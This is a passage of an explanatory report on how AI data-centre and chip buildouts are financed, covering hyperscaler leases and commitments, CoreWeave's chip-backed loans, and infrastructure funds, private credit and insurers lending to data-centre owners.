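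Augment reported that the chip financing was meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. The SPV's debt may well stay off it, but if the contract counts as a lease, Anthropic will normally have to record its own five years of rent there as the racks come into use.

Leases can also make a company's cash position look stronger than its plans would suggest. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter, but in mid-2026 it had $329.1 billion of leases that had not begun, more than a quarter of the total that Cape Fear Advisors counted at seven large technology companies. Microsoft is paying little or nothing for most of that capacity yet. When the leases start, the rent will reduce its cash every year.

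Alphabet's purchase commitments are larger than its lease commitments. At the end of September, it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of what it called "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", together about eleven times the long-term debt it reported in June. Cape Fear Advisors found $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts at mid-year. If that figure covers the same contracts as the $924 billion, Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by over $200 billion in three months.

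When Alphabet receives a server that it agreed to buy, the price moves from its commitments to its capex. Adding the $924 billion of commitments to a forecast of Alphabet's capex would therefore count many servers twice. Some of the $924 billion will also go on things other than AI, such as content.

### What the $4 trillion counts

Two central banks published totals for such promises in November 2026. The Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the US Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt.

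The totals overlap heavily, so adding them together would double-count. The Bank's figure includes debt that the companies have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies the figure covers, which include SpaceX.

| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
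|---|---|---|
| Total | Just over $4 trillion | More than $3 trillion |
| Debt already issued | Included | Excluded |
| Other commitments | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle |

Neither total is a forecast of losses, because a company that pays for a contract or a lease normally gets chips, electricity or a building in return. It loses money only to the extent that these turn out to be worth less than it paid. The best breakdown of the Federal Reserve's figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors, which rebuilt it from the seven companies' filings. It reached $3.18 trillion, made up of $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, $1.14 trillion of leases not yet begun, and $115 billion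 of guarantees for other companies.

Guarantees are the most direct exposure to someone else's failure, but they make up only about 4 percent of that total. Alphabet has the most, at $51.4 billion. Broadcom has $29 billion and Meta has $28 billion. In August, after the date of these figures, Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Including it raises the share to about 7 percent.

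Counting each guarantee at its maximum also overstates the likely cost. Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make payments, and its exposure declines over 20 years. If Anthropic had a 10 percent chance of defaulting when Broadcom's exposure was $20 billion, and selling the racks recovered half of that, Broadcom's expected loss would be $1 billion, compared with a maximum of $29 billion. The Federal Reserve's total also adds payments due over many years at face value, so $1 billion of rent in 2045 counts as much as $1 billion next year.

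The expected loss on one guarantee can understate the risk of all of them together, because a fall in demand for AI could bankrupt several tenants at once. It would also lower the price of used racks and empty data centres, so the guarantors would recover less when they had to pay more. The Federal Reserve warned that the largest technology companies might absorb losses through these connections in a downturn.

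Many of the purchase contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays even if it no longer wants the goods. They would make it harder for a hyperscaler to cut spending as quickly as its revenue fell, though they would not make it insolvent by themselves. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

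### Whether these structures hide debt

Within a single deal, an SPV can make the risks easier to see. Investors in the chip financing know which racks they can claim, which rent will repay them and who gets paid first. Broadcom knows its maximum loss. Cautious investors can buy A1 or A2, while those who want a higher interest rate can buy B. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic can use several developers at once, each with its own site and power connection, instead of waiting for one company to build everything.

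The backstops also make borrowing cheaper, but guarantors want something in return. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares for its backstop at Lake Mariner, and Broadcom sells more chips. The guarantors may therefore take part of the interest savings, through a share of TeraWulf's gains or a higher price for the racks.

Regulators worry more about what happens across many deals. In its November report, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google's relationship with Anthropic is an example of circular financing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invests in Anthropic, while Google supplies chips for Anthropic's racks and backs the rent on the buildings that house them. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet could lose its investment and a customer, and have to pay out under the backstop.

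Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that the lack of transparency can deepen a market fall because investors do not know who holds the risk. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds, which own riskier parts of the debt, hold some of that risk. Investors who cannot tell which funds will lose money may sell all of them.

Even careful readers have trouble tracing the promises. In its June filing, Broadcom referred to Anthropic only as "a customer" and to Apollo as "an investor partner". Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, identified both by comparing the filing with public announcements. The firm also had to use seven sets of accounts to break down the Federal Reserve's total, and could not establish exactly which contracts the Federal Reserve had counted.

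The companies disclose most of the large obligations in the notes to their accounts, but their reported debt alone badly understates what they have promised to pay. The notes rarely explain which guarantees depend on the same tenant, which is the information an investor would most need in a downturn.

Backstops also depend on the guarantor's ability to pay, which limits how far this kind of financing can grow. Apollo (2026) described the chip deal as the first transaction on a platform meant to support more than 20 GW of computing by 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would require up to $700 billion. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms, its maximum exposure could approach $580 billion, or almost 14 years of operating cash flow at the recent rate. Broadcom's cash flow may grow, and earlier tenants will be paying down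 their leases, but the platform will probably need other guarantors, or lenders willing to rely on AI developers alone for repayment.

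## How neoclouds borrow against chips and customer contracts

A neocloud pays more to borrow than Microsoft or Meta does, but it can borrow against their promises to pay it. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, has done this since 2023. Its lenders rely on signed customer contracts, the chips that will serve those contracts and, in most of the loans, CoreWeave itself, rather than a backstop from a stronger company.

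CoreWeave rents most of its buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing capacity. Customers usually commit to a fixed amount of capacity for several years on take-or-pay terms. At the end of 2025 the average contract lasted about five years, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. That year the company generated $3.1 billion of cash from its operations but paid $10.3 billion for property and equipment. It could not have grown nearly so fast without the contracts to show lenders.

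### How a chip loan works

CoreWeave's main tool is the delayed-draw term loan, which lenders agree in advance and pay out in stages as the borrower buys equipment. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the terms of one for $3.1 billion, signed in May. Together with the repayment clauses that Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared across seven such loans, it gives this sequence:

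1. CoreWeave signs customers and puts their contracts into a subsidiary created for the loan.
2. Lenders commit $3.1 billion to the subsidiary. It can draw the money until September 2026 and pays a fee of 0.5 percent a year on whatever it has not yet drawn.
3. CoreWeave sells chips and related equipment to the subsidiary, which pays with the borrowed money. The loan covers only part of the cost, and CoreWeave finds the rest.
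4. Customers pay for the computing, and the cash goes into the subsidiary's own account.
5. From November 2026 the subsidiary makes monthly repayments out of that account, finishing by November 2031.
6. CoreWeave can take what is left after the lenders have had their interest and principal.

The lenders can claim nearly everything the subsidiary owns. They also hold a pledge over its shares, so they could take over the subsidiary, with its contracts, instead of selling racks one at a time. They can act before the subsidiary misses a payment. Once the drawing period ends, it must have at least $1.35 of cash available for every $1 of interest and principal due. Certain bad news about an important customer contract also counts as a default.

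If all of this fails, the lenders can turn to the parent company, CoreWeave, which has guaranteed the loan. Lenders call this recourse to the parent. If a subsidiary collapsed owing $500 million and its assets sold for $400 million, the lenders could claim the remaining $100 million from CoreWeave, but they would compete with its other creditors for the money.

CoreWeave can also lose money long before a default. Under a loan from September 2025, if a customer renegotiates its contract and pays less, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to change it. CoreWeave then has to cover any shortfall with other money.

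The interest rate depends heavily on the customers. CoreWeave pays a margin on top of SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars:

| Loan in 2026 | Amount | Margin over SOFR | Final repayment | Customers, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | March 2032 | Meta |
| May | $3.1 billion | 4.5 points | November 2031 | Not disclosed |
| August | $2.6 billion | 5.5 points | September 2031 | Anthropic and two trading firms |
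| December | $4.3 billion | 3 points | After about six years | Meta |

CoreWeave's credit rating is junk, but the December loan is investment grade and drew more than $8 billion of orders from investors, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Investors are mostly judging Meta's ability to pay. In the March loan, they accepted a much weaker guarantee from CoreWeave, which covers only specified "bad acts", according to the filing text on FinancialReports. CoreWeave's guarantee therefore matters most in loans with weaker customers or shorter contracts.

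Lenders also vary how much they advance depending on the contract. One of the 2025 loans covers 90 percent of the equipment cost for one class of contract and 75 percent for another. The customers are reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* (2026). If so, on $1 billion of equipment, CoreWeave would have to put up $100 million of its own money to serve Microsoft and $250 million to serve OpenAI.

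### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type generally relied on contracts that lasted at least as long as the debt. Its $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave (2026) said in its announcement that the lenders were showing "a willingness to underwrite renewal risk", which is the risk that customers leave when their contracts end and nobody else will pay as much for the same chips.

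The size of that risk depends on how quickly CoreWeave repays, and it has left the monthly repayment percentages out of its public filings. If it draws the full $2.6 billion, the contracts run from January 2027 to December 2029, and it repays equal amounts of principal each month from February 2027, it will still owe about $975 million when the contracts end.

This loan covers at most 70 percent of the equipment cost, so $2.6 billion of debt would finance at least $3.7 billion of equipment. If the subsidiary failed at the end of 2029, the lenders would recover all their principal if the three-year-old racks sold for about 26 percent of their original cost. Lenders are protected against such a large fall in value partly because CoreWeave pays at least 30 percent of the equipment cost.

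The monthly payments leave less room for income to fall. At an interest rate of about 9 percent, the loan would need roughly $670 million of interest and principal in 2029 and $620 million in 2030. If the original contracts only just meet the required minimum, their income after running costs is about $900 million in 2029, or 1.35 times the payments. In 2030, the subsidiary could still pay its lenders if new customers brought in 31 percent less than that. But a fall of only 7 percent would break the 1.35 minimum, and CoreWeave would have to put in money or negotiate. A smaller fall in chip rental prices would be enough to cut income after running costs by 31 percent, because electricity and staff would cost about the same as before.

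The loan's arrangers first proposed a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points, but had to raise it to 5.5 and offer a larger discount, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The final margin is one point higher than the May loan's, which adds $26 million a year in interest on the full $2.6 billion. Part of the increase probably pays for renewal risk, but investors may also have been growing more nervous about CoreWeave in general, and the margin alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

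CoreWeave has reasons to want shorter contracts. Few ordinary companies will commit to five years of computing, and customers often pay a higher price for a shorter commitment. When a contract ends, CoreWeave can renew it or rent the chips to someone else, within conditions set by the lenders. It might charge more if computing is still scarce in 2030.

The mismatch is larger for buildings. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's building and other operating leases had an average of 11 years left, more than twice the length of its average customer contract. It had also signed leases worth $38.5 billion that had not yet started, with terms of five to seventeen years. If a customer leaves in 2030, CoreWeave may still owe rent on the building until 2040.

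### What CoreWeave earns and what it owes

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent on a year earlier, and its operating income was $207 million. Interest cost $846 million and it made a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), which drew on CoreWeave's results release and quarterly filing. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and had a backlog of $132.5 billion.

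CoreWeave's interest cover, which is operating income divided by interest expense, was 0.24. For a supermarket or a steelmaker, a figure that low would suggest that default was close. Its meaning for CoreWeave is less clear, because there are reasons to think the company is safer than the ratio suggests and reasons to think it is riskier.

CoreWeave had an operating loss of $46 million in 2025, after deducting about $2.4 billion of depreciation, which uses no cash. Adding the depreciation back gives roughly $2.35 billion, or 1.9 times the year's interest. New equipment temporarily lowers this ratio. CoreWeave may pay rent on a building before its racks are running, and a rack that starts running in September earns only one month of revenue that quarter, even though CoreWeave borrowed for it earlier.

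However, the ratio leaves out some interest. CoreWeave adds interest on equipment it is still installing to the cost of that equipment, and later records it as depreciation. This reduced its 2025 interest expense by $182 million. Interest cover also ignores repayments of principal, and CoreWeave has to repay $11.0 billion in 2027. The higher figure of 1.9 is flawed too, because it ignores the racks' loss of value, and CoreWeave will eventually have to replace them.

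A better test is whether interest cover improves as the new capacity starts up. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with annualised revenue of $20–21 billion, and to pay $1.05–1.15 billion of interest in the fourth quarter. It would then need an operating margin of about 21 percent to cover its interest. Its margin in the third quarter was 6 percent. The margin should rise as more capacity comes into use, but CoreWeave will probably be borrowing for the next round of equipment by then, so the margin it needs will keep changing.

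The total of $46.9 billion also mixes debts with very different prospects of repayment. Cape Fear Advisors' figures for each loan make it possible to separate them:

| Debt at 30 September 2026 | Amount | First source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Seven delayed-draw loans | $17.6 billion | Payments from the customers in each deal |
| Equipment suppliers' financing | $6.9 billion | CoreWeave |
| Revolving credit from banks | $1.2 billion | CoreWeave |
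| Bonds, convertible notes and other debt | About $21 billion | CoreWeave |

Specific customer contracts directly repay less than two-fifths of CoreWeave's debt. The other lenders depend on the cash that subsidiaries pass to the parent after paying their own lenders, or on the parent raising new money. The debt owed to these other lenders has been growing faster. CoreWeave's total debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and only about $8.0 billion of that was in the subsidiaries.

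The parent needs so much money because it has to pay part of each new deal upfront. If lenders advance 70 percent of a $10 billion purchase, CoreWeave has to supply the other $3 billion. In 2025 and early 2026 it could raise that money by selling ordinary bonds, but in the autumn the yield on some of those bonds rose above 16 percent. In November its finance chief told analysts that, at those yields, the parent did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027.

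### Convertible notes, shares and prepayments

A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. CoreWeave sold $2.6 billion of them in December 2025 at 1.75 percent interest. The ordinary notes it sold that July pay 9 percent, so the convertible notes save it about $190 million a year in interest.

Investors accept the low rate on convertible notes because they may profit if CoreWeave's share price rises. Once certain conditions are met, or in the last months before the notes fall due, investors can convert each $1,000 of notes into about 9.28 shares, which is worthwhile if the share price is above $107.80. At $150 a share, they would get stock worth $1,391. In August the price was about $88, so they would have got only $818 of stock, less than the $1,000 in cash they could get by waiting. The notes cut CoreWeave's interest bill but do little to protect it in a slump,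 because they then remain debt instead of turning into equity. CoreWeave sold another $4.2 billion of them in the third quarter of 2026.

Selling shares protects CoreWeave because it never has to repay the money. In November it set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares, about 7 percent of its total at the start of the year. Nvidia, its main chip supplier, had bought $2.0 billion of new shares earlier in the year. The proceeds of the November programme depend on the share price, which is likely to be low when lenders are also reluctant. If CoreWeave sells all 35 million shares, each $10 fall in the price reduces the proceeds by $350 million.

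CoreWeave now also raises large sums from its customers. It expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. That is roughly its average quarterly capital expenditure for 2026, which it forecasts at $37–39 billion for the full year on its own measure. Customers have prepaid in 70 percent of this year's deals, and a few have paid for the whole contract in advance.

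If a customer signs a four-year contract for $1 billion and pays $400 million upfront, CoreWeave can buy $400 million of chips without borrowing. But it then has to provide $1 billion of computing for only $600 million in new cash, so the contract can support a smaller loan. Where loan terms are public, lenders count only the unpaid part of the contract.

A prepayment is in effect a loan that CoreWeave repays in computing, and for some contracts CoreWeave records interest on the money. The customer gets scarce capacity and perhaps a better price, but risks CoreWeave delivering late or failing, in which case the customer might have to seek a refund alongside other creditors. If customers doubted CoreWeave, they would presumably be less willing to prepay, so this source of funding could shrink at the same time as the others.

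Prepayments also make cash flow look stronger, because they count as operating cash flow when they arrive. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion of them in the third quarter, more than its entire operating cash flow, so its operations would have used up cash without them (Global Data Center Hub, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, 2026). Free cash flow was about minus $7.5 billion even with the prepayments.

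CoreWeave used nearly all of these methods at once in December. It announced more than $9.5 billion of new capital, which Cape Fear Advisors, in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026), divided into its parts:

| Source | Amount | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $4.35 billion | Interest and repayment, first from Meta's contract |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | $3.0 billion | An equity stake, with the right to buy more shares at $95 |
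| Buyers of shares on the stock market | About $0.65 billion | Shares |
| A new customer | More than $1.5 billion | Computing |

Less than half of it is a conventional loan. Jane Street is also a customer that has agreed to pay CoreWeave $6 billion for computing, and its investment equals half that amount. This is another circular arrangement, but a milder one than those among AI companies, because a trading firm earns its money elsewhere and could pay its bills even if the AI boom ended.

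### Nebius and IREN

Other neoclouds raise money in much the same way. In September 2025, Nebius, based in Amsterdam, signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion through 2031. It planned to pay for the equipment with cash from the contract and debt secured against the contract. It also sold shares and convertible notes that same month.

IREN began as a bitcoin miner. In November 2025 it agreed to a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing, and Microsoft agreed to prepay 20 percent. That comes to about $1.9 billion, a third of the $5.8 billion IREN expected to spend on chips and related equipment from Dell.

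All three companies therefore sign a large customer before doing most of their spending, and use the customer's commitment to pay, or its cash, to fund the chips. They differ more in how they house the chips. IREN is installing the chips for Microsoft at a Texas site it already owned and had connected to the grid for mining, so it would have less rent to pay if Microsoft left. CoreWeave is tied to long leases. TeraWulf, another former miner, supplies only the building at Lake Mariner, so others bear the risk of the chips ageing.

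CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN also share a customer, Microsoft, so lending to all three spreads the risk less than it may seem to. If Microsoft decided in 2030 that it had enough capacity of its own, all three would be looking for new tenants for old chips at the same time.

### How well the contracts protect lenders

Evan Schlossman, whose investment fund Neostellar bought CoreWeave shares in 2024, believes critics of CoreWeave's debt are wrong. He points to its non-cancellable contracts with companies that can afford to pay. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $103.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come and expected to earn 41 percent of it by the end of 2028, according to Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains…*.

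That would be about $42.5 billion over two and a half years, compared with $35.6 billion of debt at the time. If direct running costs take 28 percent of revenue, as they did in 2025, and interest stays at its third-quarter level, about $22 billion would be left for repaying debt, head-office costs and new equipment. On those figures, CoreWeave could not repay all its debt by 2028, but it does not have to, because some of the debt and many of the contracts run into the 2030s.

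The older loans are better evidence because customers' payments have already been reducing them. CoreWeave owed $5.0 billion on its 2024 loan at the end of 2025 and $2.8 billion nine months later. The balance on its first chip loan, from 2023, had fallen from $2.0 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.1 billion. CoreWeave kept up repayments as a new generation of chips arrived and while it was reporting large losses. The loans have not yet been through a period when customers had plenty of computing to choose from.

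CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog is nearly three times its debt, but it protects lenders less than its size suggests because CoreWeave cannot earn most of it with the equipment it has. In September, the company was using about 1.7 GW of the more than 4.6 GW of power it had contracted. Filling the other 2.9 GW with racks of Nvidia's newest system would cost about $78 billion at the price Bernstein gives. Some of that power may not be for customers in the backlog, but CoreWeave will still have to raise much more money before it can collect most of the backlog revenue.

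"Take-or-pay" contracts do not require customers to pay for capacity that never arrives. If a landlord finishes a building a year late, the payments can start late too, even though CoreWeave may already have bought the chips. A long enough delay may let the customer end the contract.

CoreWeave also depends on a small number of customers. The three largest supplied 72 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its backlog has become less concentrated, with no customer above 35 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta can pay out of profits from other businesses, but OpenAI cannot. CoreWeave's lenders do not regard every customer as equally safe, and have lent less against contracts that are reportedly OpenAI's.

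The defence is therefore strongest for lenders to a subsidiary whose customer is Meta or Microsoft, because they are paid first, the loan balance falls every month, and the chips serve as collateral. It is weakest for holders of CoreWeave's bonds and shares. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 percent of the principal due in 2027 lies outside the delayed-draw loans, so the parent must find roughly $5–7 billion that no particular contract is set up to repay.

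The research firm Gartner expects 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue will not cover their costs. Even if that happens, the secured lenders may not lose much. A hyperscaler that bought a struggling neocloud for its power connections and customers would have good reason to keep repaying the chip loans, though it might pay very little for the shares.

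## Infrastructure funds, private lenders and sovereign wealth funds

Much of the outside money in these deals belongs to pension savers, life insurance customers and governments. They usually leave the choice of investments to managers such as BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and Apollo, who use some of the money to buy data centre companies and some to lend to them.

### How an infrastructure fund works

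An infrastructure fund buys assets that customers pay to use for many years, such as toll roads, pipelines and now data centres. A typical fund goes through five stages:

1. Pension funds, insurers and states commit money. A pension fund might promise $200 million but hand over nothing yet.
2. The manager finds a company to buy and calls in part of the commitments.
3. The fund borrows the rest of the price, usually through an SPV that owns the company.
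4. The company collects rent for perhaps five to ten years and spends much of it on expansion.
5. The fund sells the company to another investor or lists it on a stock exchange, then pays its investors.

The manager charges a yearly fee and often keeps about a fifth of the profit above an agreed minimum. Funds commonly aim to earn 8 to 15 percent a year, with higher targets for riskier assets. A leased building rarely earns that much by itself, so funds borrow to raise the return on their own money, which is called leverage.

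Suppose a fund buys a building for $1 billion, and the rent after running expenses is $80 million a year. The fund can pay the whole price itself, or put in $300 million and borrow $700 million at 6 percent, which costs $42 million a year in interest. If buyers always pay 12.5 times the yearly rent for such a building, the results are:

| Rent after expenses | Yearly return without debt | Yearly return with debt | What remains of the $300 million after a sale |
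|---|---|---|---|
| $88 million | 8.8% | 15.3% | $400 million |
| $80 million | 8.0% | 12.7% | $300 million |
| $60 million | 6.0% | 6.0% | $50 million |
| $40 million | 4.0% | −0.7% | Nothing, and the lenders lose $200 million |

Debt raises the yearly return only while the building earns more than the interest rate. At $60 million of rent, the building earns 6 percent of its cost, the same as the interest rate, so borrowing doesn't change the fund's yearly return. But if the fund sold the building then, it would lose five-sixths of its money, compared with a quarter if it had not borrowed. A long lease postpones this danger until the tenant defaults or the lease ends.

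### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

Aligned Data Centers, based in Dallas, builds data centres and rents them to cloud companies and other businesses, which install their own computers. Two funds run by the Australian manager Macquarie bought stakes in it in 2018 and 2020. Macquarie (2025) said Aligned grew from 85 MW at two sites to more than 5 GW across 50 data centres in the Americas. The first figure counts only working capacity and the second includes planned capacity, so working capacity grew by much less than the difference between them.

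In October 2025 the funds agreed to sell Aligned at an enterprise value (the value of its shares plus debt, minus cash) of about $40 billion, a record for a data centre company. The buyers were Abu Dhabi's technology investor MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), and the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which BlackRock, GIP, MGX and Microsoft had set up in 2024. Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's state investor Temasek also belong to AIP, according to Fortune's *BlackRock's $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush* (2025).

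Infrastructure Investor's *Macquarie exits Aligned Data Centers in $40bn sale to GIP consortium* (2025) reported that the three buyers put in $21 billion of equity. That implies about $19 billion of debt, or 48 percent of the price. The true share could differ, because a quoted enterprise value sometimes includes other items. The price quoted for AirTrunk, a data centre company that Macquarie sold in 2024, included planned capital expenditure. If the estimate is right, Aligned would have to lose more than half its value before its lenders lost any principal, a much wider margin than in the example above.

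Of that $40 billion, the $21 billion went to the previous owners, and the debt mostly paid for assets that Aligned already had. When the sale closed on 21 July 2026, three weeks later than planned, the buyers committed another $5 billion for expansion. Aligned then had 6.4 GW of working and planned capacity (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). If debt covers 75 percent of construction costs, the $5 billion would support $20 billion of construction. Buildings and power equipment cost about $13 billion per gigawatt on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, so $20 billion would pay for roughly 1.5 GW. Debt would then rise from 48 to about 57 percent of Aligned's combined debt and equity.

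AIP aims to raise $30 billion of equity and invest up to $100 billion including debt. It had raised $12.5 billion by January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal*. Unless AIP raised much more before July, GIP and MGX must have supplied at least $8.5 billion of the purchase from other sources.

Ben Way, who runs Macquarie's asset management business, told Reuters that the sale was not a warning about AI. "We don't own businesses in perpetuity," he said, in remarks quoted by the trade site Verdict. That is how these funds work, and seven years is a normal holding period. But the new owners will eventually need to sell too. Few investors can pay $21 billion, so a stock market listing looks more likely than another private sale, though companies paused some listings in the autumn of 2026.

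### Brookfield and Blackstone

Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, is seeking $10 billion for a fund devoted to AI infrastructure. With debt and money from co-investors, the fund could acquire up to $100 billion of assets. Its plans cover AI data centres, on-site power plants, computing capacity for governments and companies, and stakes in related businesses, according to the Canadian property news site RENX. The first deal was a $5 billion agreement with Bloom Energy, an American fuel-cell maker, for up to 1 GW of on-site power.

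Investors have so far promised much less than $100 billion. Brookfield's AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt businesses together attracted $10 billion in commitments in the year to September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026). The AI fund's share must be less than $10 billion. Brookfield's main fund, which invests in general infrastructure, attracted more than the AI fund, with $26 billion in the same period.

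Brookfield promised to favour "highly creditworthy counterparties and contracted cash flows", according to the property site Connect CRE. But the fund has also moved into riskier assets. Brookfield set up Radiant, a cloud company that took over Ori, a British AI cloud business. PwC, which advised Ori, called the deal one of the first to bring infrastructure fund money directly into owning "AI factories", ION Analytics reported. Radiant's investors therefore take on the risk of ageing chips, which traditional infrastructure investors leave to the tenant.

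Blackstone is an older and larger owner of data centres. It bought the American company QTS in 2021 for about $10 billion including debt, and led the group that bought AirTrunk from Macquarie in 2024 for A$24 billion (US$16 billion). Blackstone's $77 billion infrastructure fund owns part of QTS. The fund is open-ended, so it has no fixed date for selling all its assets. Blackstone's president, Jonathan Gray, said the fund had returned 18 percent a year after fees since its launch seven years earlier, according to Private Equity Wire's *Blackstone Infrastructure Partners raises $4bn in Q4*.

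That return is well above what most infrastructure funds aim for, but Blackstone still owns QTS, so some of it depends on estimates of what QTS is worth. In the autumn of 2026 QTS had to reduce a debt sale. A sale or listing of QTS would be a better test of those estimates.

Blackstone also runs a listed company, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, which lets stock market investors own data centres. In November 2026 the trust put $1.9 billion into a $5 billion portfolio of Amazon data centres. Mortgages provide half of the funding, and Amazon keeps a quarter of the ownership, according to *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Annual rent of about 7 percent of the price is guaranteed for 12 years.

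Under those terms, the owners' return depends heavily on re-letting, or finding a tenant when the lease ends. Suppose the mortgages charge 6 percent interest and the rent stays flat. The buildings earn $350 million a year, of which $150 million goes to interest and $200 million to the owners, an 8 percent return on their $2.5 billion. After 12 years the owners have received $2.4 billion, but they still owe the full $2.5 billion of mortgages. If the buildings then sell for $5 billion, the owners have earned 8 percent a year. If they sell for $2.6 billion, the owners only get back what they put in. Amazon is very likely to pay its rent, but its lease covers only the first 12 years. After that, according to the newsletter, the buildings' value will depend on their power contracts.

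### Private credit and life insurers

Private credit is lending negotiated directly with the borrower, who gets terms designed for its project and deals with only a few lenders. The lenders usually get a higher interest rate, partly because the loan may be hard to sell before it comes due.

Life insurers can accept that better than most investors. A customer who buys an annuity pays a lump sum now in return for income later, and usually pays a penalty to withdraw early. The insurer therefore knows roughly when it will need the money and can lend it until then. If it promises customers 4.5 percent, earning 6 percent instead of 5 percent on $1 billion of loans raises its margin from $5 million to $15 million a year.

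Insurers also care about ratings, because regulators make them hold more of their own capital against risky debt. Suppose the rules required $2 of capital for every $100 of investment-grade debt and $6 for every $100 of high-yield debt. A $2.58 billion loan would then tie up about $52 million of the insurer's capital if it were rated investment grade, or $155 million if it were rated high-yield. A small change in a loan's structure can therefore be worth a lot to an insurer if it moves the loan into investment grade.

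In March 2026, insurers, pension funds and other institutions agreed to lend Aligned up to $2.58 billion against six sites that were well advanced but unfinished. Aligned Data Centers (2026) said the structure was meant to let insurers hold the same capital against the loan as against investment-grade debt. The lenders' law firm, Milbank (2026), said the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents America's state insurance regulators, would decide on that treatment. PGIM, the investment arm of the insurer Prudential Financial, was an anchor lender, according to CommercialSearch's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*.

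The loan lasts three years, with two possible one-year extensions, so it does not match insurers' longest-term obligations. It also carries construction risk, which insurers have traditionally left to banks. Good collateral may justify the rating, since the sites are nearly finished and a problem at one would not necessarily affect the other five. Still, when lenders design a loan around a rating threshold, outsiders can learn less from the rating about how safe the loan is. If regulators later moved many such loans below the threshold, insurers would need more capital for all of them at once.

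Some managers own insurers. Apollo, which led the chip financing for Anthropic, owns the annuity company Athene, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. Such a manager can arrange a loan, earn a fee and place part of the loan with its own insurer. This gives borrowers quick access to very large sums, but the manager has less reason to be strict about the terms than an independent insurer has. If the loans fail, the insurer's shareholders lose first, and its customers are at risk if the losses exceed the insurer's capital.

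BlackRock manages money for many life insurers but does not own one. In July it told analysts that insurers had given it about $10 billion to invest in highly rated and infrastructure debt in 2026, according to StatementDog's *貝萊德 (BLK) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. Not all of that will go to data centres. The Bank of England lists private credit among the weak points of the financial system.

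### Securities backed by rent

Once a data centre has tenants, its owner can replace the construction loan with asset-backed securities. The owner moves the buildings and leases into an SPV, which sells notes to investors and pays them from the rent. The notes usually come in classes, like the debt in Anthropic's chip financing.

In July 2026 Aligned Data Centers (2026) sold $1.183 billion of these notes, secured by four campuses with 14 customers. It had planned to sell $905 million, but demand was high enough to sell 30 percent more. Large investment-grade tenants pay over 90 percent of the rent, so tenant default is a much smaller risk for these notes than for most of CoreWeave's loans.

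Investors expect repayment after five years, but notes like these usually have a much later legal deadline. If the owner has not repaid by the expected date, the interest rate typically rises and spare rent goes to the noteholders instead of the owner. The noteholders would then bear the risk of leases ending and buildings becoming outdated, which they had expected to leave to Aligned.

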